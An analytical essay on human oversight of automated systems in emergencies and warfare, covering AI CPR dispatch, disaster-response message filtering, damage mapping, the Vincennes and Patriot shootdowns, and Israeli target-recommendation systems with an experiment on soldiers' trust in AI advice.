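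In Copenhagen, dispatchers who saw the alert recognised 93% of cardiac arrests but began resuscitation instructions in only 65%. Some of that gap may be unavoidable, since a few callers could not reach the patient. ChatCPR, an AI system that gives the instructions itself, may help with the rest. The Safar Center's *ChatCPR, A Readily Deployable AI-Enabled CPR Instructor* reports that the system covered every item on the researchers' checklists in simulations and outperformed human dispatchers in every comparison based on real emergency calls. But the real callers were speaking to human dispatchers, so these comparisons can't show whether frightened people would follow an AI's instructions.

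### From a message to a rescue crew

A dispatcher hears the caller whether or not the software raises an alert. But commanders in a large disaster can't read every report, so they often depend on software to sort them first. If an earthquake hits a city and a man posts on social media that his neighbours are trapped in a collapsed block of flats, his post must get through several stages before it can lead anyone to send a crew.

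One system for the early stages is AIDR (Artificial Intelligence for Disaster Response). The United Nations' humanitarian office, OCHA, used it after the Nepal earthquake and during Typhoon Hagupit, according to *Twitter as a Lifeline* (2016). *Engineering Crowdsourced Stream Processing Systems* (2013) explains that someone in the response team enters keywords, and AIDR collects the tweets that contain them. If someone posting about the disaster spells their district in a way nobody listed, AIDR does not collect the post.

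Volunteers then label a small share of the collected tweets by category, such as shelter or food. As few as 200 labels can train a first classifier, which sorts the remaining tweets and improves as volunteers add more labels. *Intelligent Disaster Response via Social Media Analysis* (2017) notes that the classifier looks for words and short phrases, so a team must retrain it for every new disaster or category. A later version sorted text messages sent to UNICEF, the UN children's agency. *Enabling Digital Health by Automatic Classification of Short Messages* (2016) reports that this version accepted a label when two out of three people agreed, and that a UNICEF expert passed the sorted messages to specialists.

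As in other labelling work, people are well placed to judge the messages they see, but they see very few, and the classifier decides on the rest.

*Clustering of Social Media Messages for Humanitarian Aid Response during Crisis* (2020) describes a classifier that reduced a full collection of 37,768 crisis tweets to 14,073. Before the model was used, paid workers labelled 1,208 tweets and found 482 of them (39.9%) informative. The researchers checked 300 of the labels themselves, and their agreement with the workers' majority was fairly good, with a kappa of 0.71.

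If 39.9% of the whole collection was informative, it contained about 15,070 informative tweets. The model must have discarded about 1,000 of them, even if every tweet it kept was informative. Because of sampling error, this minimum could be anywhere from almost zero to about 2,000. The number of informative tweets discarded rises by one for each uninformative tweet the model kept.

The researchers next sorted tweets by whether they asked for help or offered it, and by the type of aid. They drew the test examples for both tasks only from the 14,073 tweets that the first model had kept, so even a high score would not account for the requests for help that model had discarded. A command centre that measures each stage of its system separately can also overlook requests discarded at an earlier stage.

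Accuracy figures from different projects are also hard to compare, because each project divides messages into its own categories. *Lightweight Machine Learning for Classifying Disaster-Related Social Media Posts* (2026) uses CrisisBench, a collection that converts labels from several datasets to one scheme and drops the records that don't fit. Its results therefore apply to that scheme, and a relief agency that uses other categories could get different results.

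Responders to a call for help on social media still have to find the person who posted it. After Hurricane Harvey in 2017, researchers trained classifiers to identify tweets from victims and from volunteers with boats. *Coordinating Disaster Emergency Response with Heuristic Reinforcement Learning* (2018) reports that they could locate a tweet directly if it included coordinates or a specific address. A post with neither may be just as urgent, but a crew can't tell from it where to go.

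### Damage maps

Satellite images can supply some of what the messages leave out. A damage-mapping model marks buildings that seem to have collapsed, often by comparing images from before and after the disaster. SAPEA's *Artificial Intelligence in Emergency and Crisis Management* (2025), an evidence review by European science academies for the European Commission, lists this among the tasks that AI does effectively, because it can cover large areas in nearly real time.

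A high accuracy score does not guarantee a useful damage map. Suppose that 500 of a city's 10,000 buildings have collapsed, and a model marks 80% of the collapsed buildings but also 5% of the standing ones. That is 400 collapsed buildings and 475 intact ones. The model's accuracy is 94.25%, slightly worse than the 95% a blank map would score. A crew sent to a marked building would find it standing more than half the time, and 100 collapsed buildings would appear intact on the map.

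The same map could still help a commander choose between districts. If two districts had 1,000 buildings each, with 200 collapsed in one and 20 in the other, the model would mark about 200 buildings in the first and 65 in the second. It would understate the difference but rank the districts correctly.

This works only if the model makes errors at a similar rate in both places. SAPEA warns that damage-mapping models perform worse on regions, hazards or building types they were not trained on. If the second district had unfamiliar roofs and the model wrongly marked 20% of its standing buildings, the map would show 212 marks there, more than in the district with ten times as many collapsed buildings. A commander who saw only the totals would send the crews to the wrong district. Nothing on the map would reveal the mistake, but a few minutes spent checking the original images might.

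### What the commander never sees

The last stage combines the sorted messages and the map into a list of places ranked by urgency and proposes which crew to send where. The commander who approves the proposal is a human in the loop, but the system had already dropped most of the messages at an earlier stage without human involvement.

Suppose that the keywords, the classifier, the location search and the ranking each let through 90% of the genuine emergencies they receive. If the losses are independent, about 66% (0.9⁴) of the emergencies reach the commander, who would miss the other third even after judging every item on the list perfectly. In the terms used earlier, *c* is zero for everything the system filtered out, however skilled or careful the reviewer is.

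The Copenhagen dispatchers were in a much better position than a disaster commander, because they could still hear the caller describe a man who wasn't breathing when the software failed to flag a cardiac arrest. The commander sees nothing of an earthquake victim whose post fails to get through.

An analyst can partly remedy this by reading a random sample of the discarded messages. The model in the 2020 study discarded 23,695 tweets. Reading 300 of them would take 50 minutes at ten seconds each. If none was a call for help, calls for help would probably make up less than 1% of all the discarded tweets (a standard rule of thumb for 95% confidence is three divided by the number checked). But 1% of 23,695 is 237 tweets, so the sample could rule out a large failure of the filter but could not show that nobody was missed.

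Sampling also can't recover reports that nobody sent. An area that sends no messages may be unharmed, or it may have lost its power and phone network. SAPEA argues that monitoring a crisis therefore requires informal sources and people with local knowledge. A classifier that sorts only incoming messages can't detect a village's silence, but a commander who knows that the village normally has a busy market that day may find it alarming.

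### Deciding who gets help first

Even with complete information, a ranking depends on what its designer chose to value. A social vulnerability index, for example, scores areas by how badly a disaster is likely to affect their residents. SAPEA describes research that ranked the communes of Burkina Faso in two ways from the same datasets. One index, INFORM, used weights based on theory, and the other used weights derived from statistical patterns in the data. Many communes ranked among the most vulnerable on one index and among the least vulnerable on the other.

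No measurement could settle which ranking was right, because nobody can observe vulnerability directly the way a doctor can confirm a cardiac arrest. A relief coordinator who receives only the final ranking would not know that an equally defensible method reverses it. With both rankings, the coordinator could at least see where they differ and ask someone who knows those communes.

Ambulance services face a smaller version of the problem when several patients are waiting and only one ambulance is free. *Stewarding scarce response capacity* explains that Sweden organises call-taking nationally but dispatch locally, so a dispatcher may have to choose between patients using notes from calls that somebody else took. Spangler, Morelli and colleagues (2026), in *Machine learning assisted differentiation of low acuity patients at dispatch*, ran a randomised trial of software that scores patients'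 risk in this situation. The trial covered adults whom a nurse had assessed as needing a low-priority ambulance, and dispatchers had the scores to help them prioritise half of these patients. The main outcome concerned which patient the first available ambulance went to. This is a good way to test a ranking, because it can be checked against the patients' later condition.

A commander deciding whom to evacuate can seldom check whether an AI's recommendation is right, because each disaster differs from the last and nobody learns what would have happened under another plan. Some decisions also can't be reversed in time. For example, a bus sent to one suburb may not get back before the flood reaches another.

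The values at stake are also hard to turn into instructions for a machine. A relief agency's commitment to humanity and impartiality may not settle whether to evacuate a hospital with 80 patients before an estate with 400 healthy residents. Any program that ranks the two must have an answer built in, probably by someone who wasn't thinking of this hospital. SAPEA, whose working group was chaired by the crisis-management researcher Tina Comes, advises against referring such choices to an AI tool. It adds that the classic models of automation assume one operator in a stable setting. In a disaster, police, charities and volunteers all act at once, and a plan may be out of date because people with boats have already reached the street.

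Automation can still be appropriate where people can make the difficult choices in advance. An earthquake warning may give only seconds, too little time to consult anyone, so it makes sense to stop trains automatically. Some aid agencies agree to release money when a flood or drought forecast passes a fixed threshold. People argue about the threshold months beforehand, when they have time to consider who will be left out.

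### When people cannot keep up

The argument for filtering is that nobody could read everything anyway. At ten seconds each, the 37,768 tweets in the 2020 study would take one person 105 hours to read. The 14,073 that the model kept would take 39 hours, which a team of eight could manage in an afternoon. Without the model, the team would have to ignore most messages or stop after the first few thousand, and would miss any urgent message that arrived late.

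Two articles by practitioners make this case more generally. In *Crisis management*, Lavaux (who coordinates crisis management for Brussels) and Garcia argue that there are often too few staff to process the data from sensors, satellites and social media. One of their examples is AlertCalifornia, a camera network that uses AI to detect 50 to 300 incidents a day in the state's forests. Even with enough staff, people watching those screens would soon lose concentration.

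Scotti di Uccio, in *AI and Human-Machine Teaming in Civil Emergencies*, says that wildfires, floods and cyberattacks now leave minutes or even seconds to act. He runs a security engineering firm, and the article offers no measurements of how much faster or better AI would make the response. He wants managers to stay on the loop and the system to explain its recommendations, such as "Evacuate Zone 4" because of a tidal surge, blocked roads and strong winds. A commander could call a patrol to check whether the roads are blocked, but checking the surge forecast in the same few minutes would be much harder.

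Human reporting is also unreliable. SAPEA cites research that describes humanitarian situation reports as "fundamentally confused", and officials who summarise the news for a commander also leave things out. The commander can at least ask those officials what they omitted and why. A good filter should allow the same check by letting the commander open the discarded messages from a particular street.

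After the 2015 Nepal earthquake, the relief organisation Rescue Global used a system from a research project called ORCHID, which filtered and located reports and combined them with satellite images in a shared picture of the situation. When time was short, the responders let the software draft a plan and then revised it. The software then monitored whether the plan's assumptions still held, for instance whether a road had closed. This division of labour is sensible because people can change a draft more easily than they can reconstruct a finished recommendation.

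SAPEA says the deployment helped save lives, but does not compare it with a similar response without the software. The system put into practice Nick Jennings's idea of "human-agent collectives", and Jennings belonged to the group that wrote the review.

More recent pilots have not filled the gap. *From Data to Decisions* (Pizzini, Rukundo and Chataigner, 2026) describes an "AI Situation Room" that the humanitarian organisation iMMAP has tried in disasters and other crises. Its language models gather evidence, propose alternative interpretations and attach a confidence level to each, while analysts review the work at critical stages. Pizzini and colleagues report that this reduces mental overload and makes judgements easier to trace. Their conference abstract gives no figures for either effect or for how often the analysts caught the models' mistakes.

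### The European advice

SAPEA's main conclusion is that AI is best suited to well-defined tasks with plenty of data, in frequent disasters such as floods and wildfires. It is less suited to unprecedented events and unfamiliar places, and people should make decisions that involve moral trade-offs. During a response, teams should be able to see how uncertain an output is and when not to use it, and should have an agreed way to overrule it. SAPEA also suggests that governments consider certifying crisis tools after independent audits and adding AI to existing emergency exercises.

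The review finds no evidence yet on how much control people need over different uses of AI in crisis management. It also finds that existing tools do not consistently include a human in the loop or test the arrangement under stress. Organisers of an exercise could run such a test quite cheaply by planting a few urgent messages that the filter is likely to discard and a few false reports that it is likely to rank highly, then counting how many the commanders notice.

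Academia Europaea's *Artificial Intelligence in Emergency and Crisis Management* reports that the European Commission's Group of Chief Scientific Advisors, drawing on the review, wants a risk assessment that compares AI tools with other options. Such a comparison would be more informative than another accuracy score. In Copenhagen, only the comparison of dispatchers with and without the alert showed how little the software's better detection rate helped. A command centre could also compare the software with spending the same money on two more analysts or a better radio network.

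The advisors also recommend training staff to use both AI and non-AI tools in a crisis, according to PreventionWeb's *Artificial intelligence in emergency and crisis management*. Staff will need both even when no disaster has cut the power. The Copenhagen software, for example, was often down because its servers were too small.

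## Air defence crews: the Vincennes and the Patriot batteries

Air-defence crews must decide whether to shoot something down, often with as little time as emergency dispatchers have. Software tracks what the radar detects and helps the crew work out which objects are threats. In 1988, the crew of the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, although the ship's computers had recorded its flight accurately. In 2003, American Patriot missile crews shot down two friendly aircraft after the Patriot software had reported enemy missiles.

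### Seven minutes on the Vincennes

The Vincennes carried Aegis, a combat system that links radar to computers, screens and missiles. On 3 July 1988, the ship was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas for Dubai with about 290 people on board. The airport was also a military airfield, and Iran had recently moved F-14 fighters there. Intelligence reports had warned of a possible attack that weekend.

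Aircraft carry identification friend or foe (IFF) equipment, which automatically answers a radio query with a code. Any aircraft can send a Mode III code, but only military aircraft send Mode II. Flight 655 sent the same Mode III code throughout. Investigators later compared the ship's data tapes with the crew's testimony. Their report, the US Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988), gives this sequence:

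| Minutes after take-off | Distance (nautical miles) | Altitude in Aegis (feet) | What the crew did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 47 | – | An operator marked the aircraft "unknown, assumed enemy" |
| 1 | 44 | 2,500 | The identification supervisor checked the airline timetable |
| 2 | 40 | about 4,000 | The ship began radio warnings |
| 3 | 34 | 6,160 | The supervisor reported a Mode II code, and an operator labelled the aircraft "F-14" |
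| 4 | 29 | 7,000 | An officer called out that it might be a commercial aircraft; the ship reported an F-14 to headquarters |
| 5 | 20 | 10,000 | The captain held his fire |
| 6 | 16 | 11,230 | The captain heard that the aircraft was descending, and decided to fire |
| 7 | 10 | 12,950 | The ship launched two missiles, which hit the aircraft at 13,500 feet |

The Mode II code probably came from another aircraft. The supervisor had selected Flight 655 as it took off, but his IFF equipment did not follow the airliner automatically. The equipment kept querying the area around Bandar Abbas for almost 90 seconds, and a military aircraft on the ground there could have replied. Atmospheric conditions that day could have carried such a signal to the ship. The main Aegis computers never linked a Mode II code to the airliner.

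The reports that the aircraft was descending are harder to explain, because the operator who made most of them had a console readout showing its altitude rising. The investigators, advised by a Navy psychiatrist and a physiologist, thought that stress had led him to fit the data to an attack he already expected. They also allowed that he might simply have called out the falling distance and others took it for altitude. Three colleagues supported his account, but they may not have reached it independently. If so, their agreement was weak evidence, like agreement among labellers who make the same mistake.

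The officer who advised the captain on air threats had the correct altitude on a readout in front of him. He passed on the operators' report without checking the readout, and later said of the operators, "I had no reason to doubt them." The large screens that the senior officers shared showed an aircraft's position, course and speed, but could not show its current altitude. The captain was also directing the fight against the gunboats, and had known of the aircraft for less than four minutes when he decided to fire on it.

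### What Aegis knew

Later accounts present the shootdown as a case of people rejecting a machine's correct output. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, write that Aegis identified the aircraft as civilian. Kahn and colleagues repeat this in their study of officer cadets, as an example of the harm algorithm aversion can do.

The official investigation found that the Vincennes's Aegis system recorded a steady climb and a Mode III code, both consistent with an airliner, but did not identify the aircraft as one. Admiral William Crowe, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, wrote in his endorsement of the report that nobody had ever promised that Aegis could identify the type of aircraft it was tracking, and that people still had to judge this. The ship's radar operators could not tell a large aircraft from a small one. The crew themselves labelled the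 aircraft, first as "unknown, assumed enemy" and then as "F-14".

The crew had correct data, which few of them consulted at the critical moment, and a wrong label that they had entered themselves. They therefore had no correct recommendation to reject. Algorithm aversion describes this poorly, because the officers who failed to check the readout seem to have trusted their colleagues more than they distrusted the computer.

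The data could not have proved that the aircraft was harmless, because Iranian military aircraft also sent Mode III codes and sometimes followed civilian air routes. Crowe argued that the captain would have had to treat the aircraft as a possible attacker even without the false reports. General George Crist, the head of US Central Command, thought the report of a rapid descent "may have been pivotal". Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the investigation, concluded that the captain might not have fired if he had relied only on the information in Aegis.

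The captain of another American ship, the USS Sides, noted the aircraft's altitude as 11,000 feet and judged that it was not a threat. This suggests that accurate data could help, though his decision was easier because the aircraft's course would not bring it close to his ship. The investigators belonged to the same armed forces as the crew and found nobody negligent, so their judgements of blame deserve some caution. Their account of the flight is more reliable because it is based on tapes that contradicted the crew.

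### The Patriot shootdowns

A Patriot battery has a radar, a control station and missile launchers. In semi-automatic mode, the operator is in the loop and must authorise each shot, while in automatic mode the operator is on the loop and the system fires unless someone stops it. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the batteries' main task was to intercept ballistic missiles. They could also defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radars.

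On the night of 22 March, a British Tornado returning from a mission over Iraq began its descent towards a base in Kuwait. A Patriot battery's software classified it as an anti-radiation missile because of its flight path and because it did not answer the IFF query. According to the British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), the software's criteria were very broad because they covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, not just those Iraq was known to have. The Patriot crew, who had about a minute to decide, fired and killed the pilot and navigator.

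The battery crew had very little to check the classification against. The Tornado's IFF had a fault, probably a loss of power, that the aircrew did not know about. The battery could send encrypted IFF queries but lacked the codes for a simpler mode that all coalition aircraft used. Its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the battery crew could reach headquarters only through a neighbouring battery and could not see the wider air picture. FlightGlobal reports that they were monitoring up to 50 tracks.

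If the crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But the Army had trained Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. The training also focused on recognising generic threats and covered too little about false alarms or the weapons Iraq had. Waiting would have been dangerous too, because a real anti-radiation missile would have been aimed at the battery's radar.

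After this shootdown, commanders kept the batteries in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so that nothing could fire until someone made a launcher ready. Electromagnetic interference then produced a false ballistic missile on the radar. The officer in charge at the battalion's command post ordered the batteries to bring their launchers to ready, meaning only to prepare. Because the batteries were in automatic mode, the first available launcher fired, and its missile destroyed a US Navy F/A-18 and killed the pilot. Hawley (2017), in *Patriot Wars*, explains that the officer either did not know about the automatic mode or forgot it under pressure. Commanders had added a human decision without making sure that the person making it knew what the order would do.

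### When a rare error is common enough to matter

The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US defence secretary, found three main weaknesses in the use of Patriot. The encrypted IFF system performed very poorly, as it already had in many exercises. Air-defence systems shared too little information, which could leave a battery "very much alone". The Army ran Patriot largely automatically and trained operators to trust its software, an approach ill-suited to the war they were fighting.

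The Board accepted that such automation would be necessary in a heavy missile attack. Patriot had engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it defended, with eight successes and one probable success. But coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in the same 30 days, more than 4,000 for every missile engaged.

These figures show why crews needed different levels of trust in the two situations. Patriot shot down only two friendly aircraft in 41,000 sorties, or one in 20,500, but those two were among just 11 targets it engaged, so a decision to fire was right only 82% of the time. If the same error rate per sortie applied in a heavy attack, with 200 enemy missiles and 1,000 friendly sorties, the system would mistakenly shoot down an average of 0.05 aircraft, and more than 99.9% of its engagements would be right. This share would rise without any improvement in the software,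 because there would be far more missiles to find and far fewer friendly aircraft to mistake for them.

This calculation is rough, because each sortie could pass several batteries, and the Board estimated that there were millions of chances for a mistake. The figures also don't include the number of false tracks the crews recognised and left alone, which is needed to calculate how often their checks worked.

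The Board recommended more operator control, with new software, displays and training to support it. That support is essential, because even with full authority the Patriot crew could not have learned that the Tornado was friendly when the aircraft's IFF system was silent and the battery had no link to headquarters.

### Hawley's explanation

Hawley is an engineering psychologist who worked on Patriot for more than 35 years and led the Army's efforts to improve operators' vigilance after the shootdowns. He traces the automatic mode to Safeguard, a system designed to intercept nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Almost anything Safeguard detected in a nuclear war would have been a target. Patriot operated at lower altitudes, where it could encounter friendly aircraft. Its rules were too "brittle" to handle unusual or ambiguous cases reliably.

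When the Army introduced Patriot in 1984, it advised against using the automatic mode. That changed in the 1991 Gulf War, because ballistic missiles arrived too fast for people to manage each step of an interception. Hawley believes that Patriot's apparent success made the Army complacent, and that it ignored reports of near misses with friendly aircraft. In 1992 he warned against using the automatic mode, but his warning had no effect.

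In Hawley's view, the Army failed to see that supervising an automatic system is a different job from operating one by hand. Patriot also gave operators few ways to influence an automatic engagement short of stopping it. After the shootdowns, a general asked Hawley how to make crews vigilant at the right moment when they faced "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic." Twenty years before the invasion, Bainbridge had described much the same problem in control rooms.

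An Army board recommended a reprimand for the officer who had ordered the launchers to ready, because he had not stopped the missile in flight. Hawley thought this unfair, since the crews in both shootdowns had done what the Army trained them to do. He had a personal interest in being proved right about his warnings, but the British inquiry and the Defense Science Board also criticised the training and operating rules.

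### Two ways to run similar machines

Patriot and Aegis have similar modes, ranging from manual identification to automatic firing with a person able to intervene. Kahn and colleagues argue that the Army and Navy nevertheless encouraged different habits. By 2002, Army guidance had made automatic engagement Patriot's default mode, and critics described Patriot training as rote drills with little practice in judgement. The Navy had several qualified sailors help identify each aircraft, and its training stressed human responsibility and the possibility of equipment failure.

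Giving operators formal authority did not reliably stop the system's errors. Kahn and colleagues report that at least one Patriot shootdown happened in semi-automatic mode, after an operator confirmed the system's mistaken classification.

The evidence about the Navy is weaker. Kahn and colleagues cite a training manual from 1991, three years after the Vincennes shootdown, so it cannot show what that crew had learned. The manual warns that IFF equipment may be faulty, but it also tells sailors who are short of time and get no correct reply to assume that the aircraft is an enemy. A sailor who followed this advice could distrust the machine and still shoot down an airliner.

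*Machine Failing* (2024) offers an explanation other than doctrine, attributing both disasters partly to the way armed forces buy and develop software. The details also fit this explanation. On the Vincennes, the shared screens omitted altitude and the IFF equipment did not follow a selected aircraft, and the official investigation recommended that the Navy look at changing both. Crews can depend too much on colleagues partly because the display makes it quicker to ask a colleague than to check the data.

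Still, training a crew to trust the machine and training it to rely on human judgement each lead to predictable errors. A crew that trusts the system can fire in time at a real missile, but will also fire at a friendly aircraft that the system mistakes for one. A crew that relies on its own judgement can hold fire in that case, but it can also convince itself of a threat that the data do not support. General training in trust or distrust changes how readily people overrule the system, but does not make them better at spotting its mistakes. To catch the errors in these cases, the Patriot crew needed a working link to headquarters, and the officers on the Vincennes needed the altitude displayed where they were already looking.

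### The USS Gettysburg

Air defence crews can still mistake friendly aircraft for threats. In December 2024, the USS Gettysburg, a cruiser of the same class as the Vincennes, shot down an F/A-18 from the carrier it was accompanying in the Red Sea and narrowly missed another. The aircrew survived. The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* reports that the jet was identified aboard the cruiser as an anti-ship cruise missile, like those Yemen's Houthi forces had fired at the ships that day.

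The Navy published its investigation a year later. According to findings quoted by Janes, the cruiser had too few opportunities to train with the rest of the carrier group, the group lacked cohesion, and the cruiser's crew lacked "forceful backup", meaning they did not challenge a mistake strongly enough. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) adds that failed equipment contributed and commanders saw the danger too late to send the code word for possible friendly fire.

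This case partly resembles the Vincennes, where an officer suggested that the aircraft might be commercial and the captain only raised a hand in acknowledgement. As in Kuwait, faulty equipment and poor coordination made it harder to recognise a friendly aircraft. But these findings do not show whether the crew trusted a wrong classification or made one themselves, so the case is not clear evidence of automation bias or its opposite.

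### From written rules to machine learning

The Aegis and Patriot systems in the 1988 and 2003 cases followed rules that people had written, whereas a machine-learning system learns patterns from examples. Operators face much the same difficulties with both kinds of system. A crew with one minute and no second source of information cannot check a neural network's answer any better than a rule's. The effect of 41,000 friendly sorties would also apply to any classifier that sometimes makes mistakes. A learned model can also be brittle if the war it is used in differs from its training data.

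The fault would be harder to find and correct in a neural network, however. The British inquiry could identify the criteria that the Tornado had met and recommend narrowing them, but a neural network has no such list to inspect. Its developers could retrain it with more examples of descending aircraft, but would then have to test whether it had become worse at recognising missiles. Kahn and colleagues add that AI errors today are often plausible, and so harder for operators to notice. A model that combined altitude, speed and IFF codes into a single verdict of "hostile" could also hide the kind of conflict that a glance at the altitude would have revealed on the Vincennes.

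A machine learning model trained on many real flights might also distinguish a landing Tornado from a missile better than Patriot's broad criteria did. Ramos (2026), in *We Shot the Wrong People*, opposes autonomous weapons in close combat on the ground but accepts that they may work in the air, where he considers it straightforward for sensors to tell objects apart. It was harder over the Persian Gulf in 1988. Civilian air routes covered at least half of the Gulf's navigable waters, more than 1,000 commercial flights crossed it each week, and military aircraft sometimes used the same routes. Aegis measured Flight 655's height and course accurately, but an attacking aircraft could have flown much the same path.

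## Target recommendations in Gaza and the experiments on soldiers

Officers who plan air strikes can usually take longer over a decision than air-defence crews, but they may have thousands of decisions to make. During the war in Gaza that began in October 2023, Israeli intelligence units used software to recommend buildings and people as targets, and an officer had to approve each recommendation. Journalists have reported that some approvals were close to automatic. Yet when researchers gave soldiers and officer cadets similar advice in experiments, most did not simply follow it.

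### Gospel and Lavender

According to IEMed (2025), a Mediterranean research institute, the two best-known systems of the Israel Defense Forces (IDF) are Gospel, which finds fixed targets such as buildings, and Lavender, which helps to identify people. The fullest description of how they work is *Israel Built An ‘AI Factory’ For War. It Unleashed It In Gaza* (Dwoskin, 2024), a Washington Post investigation reprinted by the NZ Herald. Over a dozen people who knew the systems spoke to the Post, many of them anonymously; Israel makes it a crime to describe military technology without permission.

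Gospel combines the results of hundreds of algorithms that search intercepted messages, satellite images and social networks. It gives the coordinates of suspected tunnels, rockets and other military sites. One algorithm searched thousands of satellite photographs for a fabric that Hamas used to hide digging, which cut a week's work to 30 minutes. An analyst vets each recommendation, and a senior officer adds those that pass to the "target bank", a list of places and people the army may strike. Before the war, analysts had to confirm each target with at least two independent sources, and a military lawyer had to validate it.

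Lavender gives each person a percentage score for their likelihood of belonging to Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad. The score can rise if the person is in a WhatsApp group with a known militant, often changes address or phone number, or appears in Hamas files. Changes of address or phone number are weak evidence in a war, because families who flee the bombing may change both.

A score becomes a recommendation only when somebody sets a threshold. Suppose that 20,000 people score above 90 and 95% of them are militants, while another 17,000 score between 80 and 90 and 84% of them are militants. A threshold of 90 produces a list of 20,000 people, 1,000 of whom are not militants. A threshold of 80 produces a list of 37,000, 3,720 of whom are not militants. The longer list has an error rate of about 10%, but the rate is 16% among the people added and 5% among the rest. An analyst who sees only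 that the system has marked someone cannot tell which group the person is in. A commander who lowers the threshold from 90 to 80 therefore adds 2,720 errors before any analyst reviews the list. IEMed includes a low threshold for identifying targets among the concerns people have raised about the IDF's use of AI.

The IDF disputes that Lavender chooses targets. In a statement quoted by Today in the Markets, it described the system as a database that analysts used to verify targets they had already identified, and said that its procedures require an individual assessment of each one. AFCEA reports a similar argument about Gospel from Tal Mimran, a former IDF legal adviser, who calls it a decision-support tool whose recommendations commanders may disregard. These descriptions don't settle how much the systems influence targeting, since a list of people with scores can reasonably be called a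 database and still determine whom the analysts investigate.

According to Dwoskin, an analyst could open the data behind a prediction, but reports to senior commanders did not show whether a target had come from an algorithm or from human sources. One former official doubted that the people who wrote the reports always knew the source. A commander could therefore approve a target without knowing that an algorithm had recommended it.

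### How much checking took place

In April 2024, the journalist Yuval Abraham made Lavender public in +972 Magazine's *‘Lavender’*, an investigation based on the accounts of six Israeli intelligence officers. They said that in the first weeks of the war the army relied almost completely on the system, which marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. Officers had sweeping approval to adopt its lists without having to examine the intelligence behind them. In a passage reproduced in Longreads' *Lavender* (2024), one source called the human role a "rubber stamp" and said that people typically spent about 20 seconds on each target, just to make sure it was a man. They did so although they knew the system was wrong in roughly 10% of cases.

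At 20 seconds each, 37,000 approvals would take one analyst about 206 hours, or 26 eight-hour days. If 10% of the names were wrong, the list contained 3,700 people who should not have been on it. Checking that a target is male can catch only the women among them. If one in twenty of them was a woman, even a flawless check would remove 185 names and leave 3,515. In the terms used earlier, *c* would be 0.05, and the list's accuracy would rise from 90% to about 90.5%.

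The 37,000 figure counts the people whom the system marked, not those whom officers approved or aircraft struck. It is also unclear what counts as an error, because +972's sources said that Lavender sometimes marked people with only a loose connection to a militant group. Lavender's score cannot determine whether such a person is a lawful target, which is a legal question.

Dwoskin's sources said instead that vetting a recommendation from Gospel or Lavender took between three minutes and five hours. Kahn and colleagues cite her investigation when they conclude that the reports of approvals within seconds were probably wrong, and that the use of Lavender reflected the level of confidence Israeli commanders had chosen to accept. But her investigation also supports much of +972's account of how little a check could involve. At the start of the war, the army reduced the number of human sources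 it required to confirm a Lavender prediction from two to one. One soldier said that poorly trained troops sometimes attacked people without any corroboration, and another person said that at times they only had to confirm that the target was male.

About 300 soldiers worked around the clock in the IDF's target centre early in the war. If a third of them were on duty at any moment and all of those vetted names from Lavender, the whole list would have taken this long:

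| Time spent on each person | Total work | Time for 100 analysts |
|---|---|---|
| 20 seconds | 206 hours | about 2 hours |
| 3 minutes | 1,850 hours | 18.5 hours |
| 30 minutes | 18,500 hours | 7.7 days |
| 5 hours | 185,000 hours | 77 days |

The real times would be longer, because the same soldiers also vetted buildings and did other work. Still, it seems a centre could have spent half an hour on each person. If it spent 20 seconds, the reason would have been a decision about pace more than a shortage of staff. Human Rights Watch argues in *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) that an army that deliberately shortens the time for verifying targets cannot use lack of time as an excuse for not taking the precautions the law requires.

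More time helps only if the analyst has evidence to check the recommendation against. The IDF obtained live photographs of people in their homes and used facial recognition to compare them with pictures of Hamas members in Lavender's database. The matches seemed accurate, but some soldiers worried that nobody was confirming that the people were still active members. A match shows only that the man in the house is the man in the database, not whether he should be listed there.

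Software also supplied some of the information about civilians. A soldier told Dwoskin that in one campaign against about 50 buildings in northern Gaza, his unit estimated how many people remained in a district by counting the phones connected to a nearby mast, then divided this by the number of residents. If the result was 25% or less, a green light appeared and the building could go to a commander for a decision. If 450 of a district's 1,000 residents were still there but only 240 had a phone switched on, because the others were children or had flat batteries, the software would show 24% and a green light. The true figure would be 45%, so a commander who approved the strike would be relying on a wrong estimate.

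The IDF told the Washington Post that such tools had, if anything, reduced harm to civilians and made the human-led process more accurate. It has not published data that would let outsiders test this claim.

### An experiment with Israeli soldiers

Many lawyers and ethicists attribute hurried approvals to automation bias, arguing that people defer to a computer because it seems objective. *Black Box Warfare* (2026), by Ryan Shandler, Michael Gross and Yahli Shereshevsky, tested this explanation on 2,015 Israeli military personnel. The researchers built a replica of a real targeting system for two experiments. According to the University of Haifa's *The Use of Military AI Tools vs. “Traditional” Decision-Making in Targeting Processes*, participants assessed intelligence from either an AI system or human analysts about a target. A difference in how often they approved a strike could therefore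 show which source they trusted more.

Shereshevsky (2026), in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, reports that participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from an AI system, particularly when the strike would cause a lot of collateral damage (harm to civilians and their property). The gap disappeared when participants received more detailed information. The researchers found no evidence of automation bias, although Shereshevsky stresses that this is a single study with clear limitations.

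According to the abstract, which Schneier (2026) quotes in *AI for Military Support*, the added explanations also led to "more thoughtful evaluations" of the advice. A reader who summarised the paper's tables in a comment on that post adds that participants in the second experiment saw three pieces of source data, and that men, conservatives and people who felt vengeful towards the enemy approved more strikes. Vengefulness could matter in the field, since it was presumably stronger in the weeks after the Hamas attack of 7 October than it is in most surveys.

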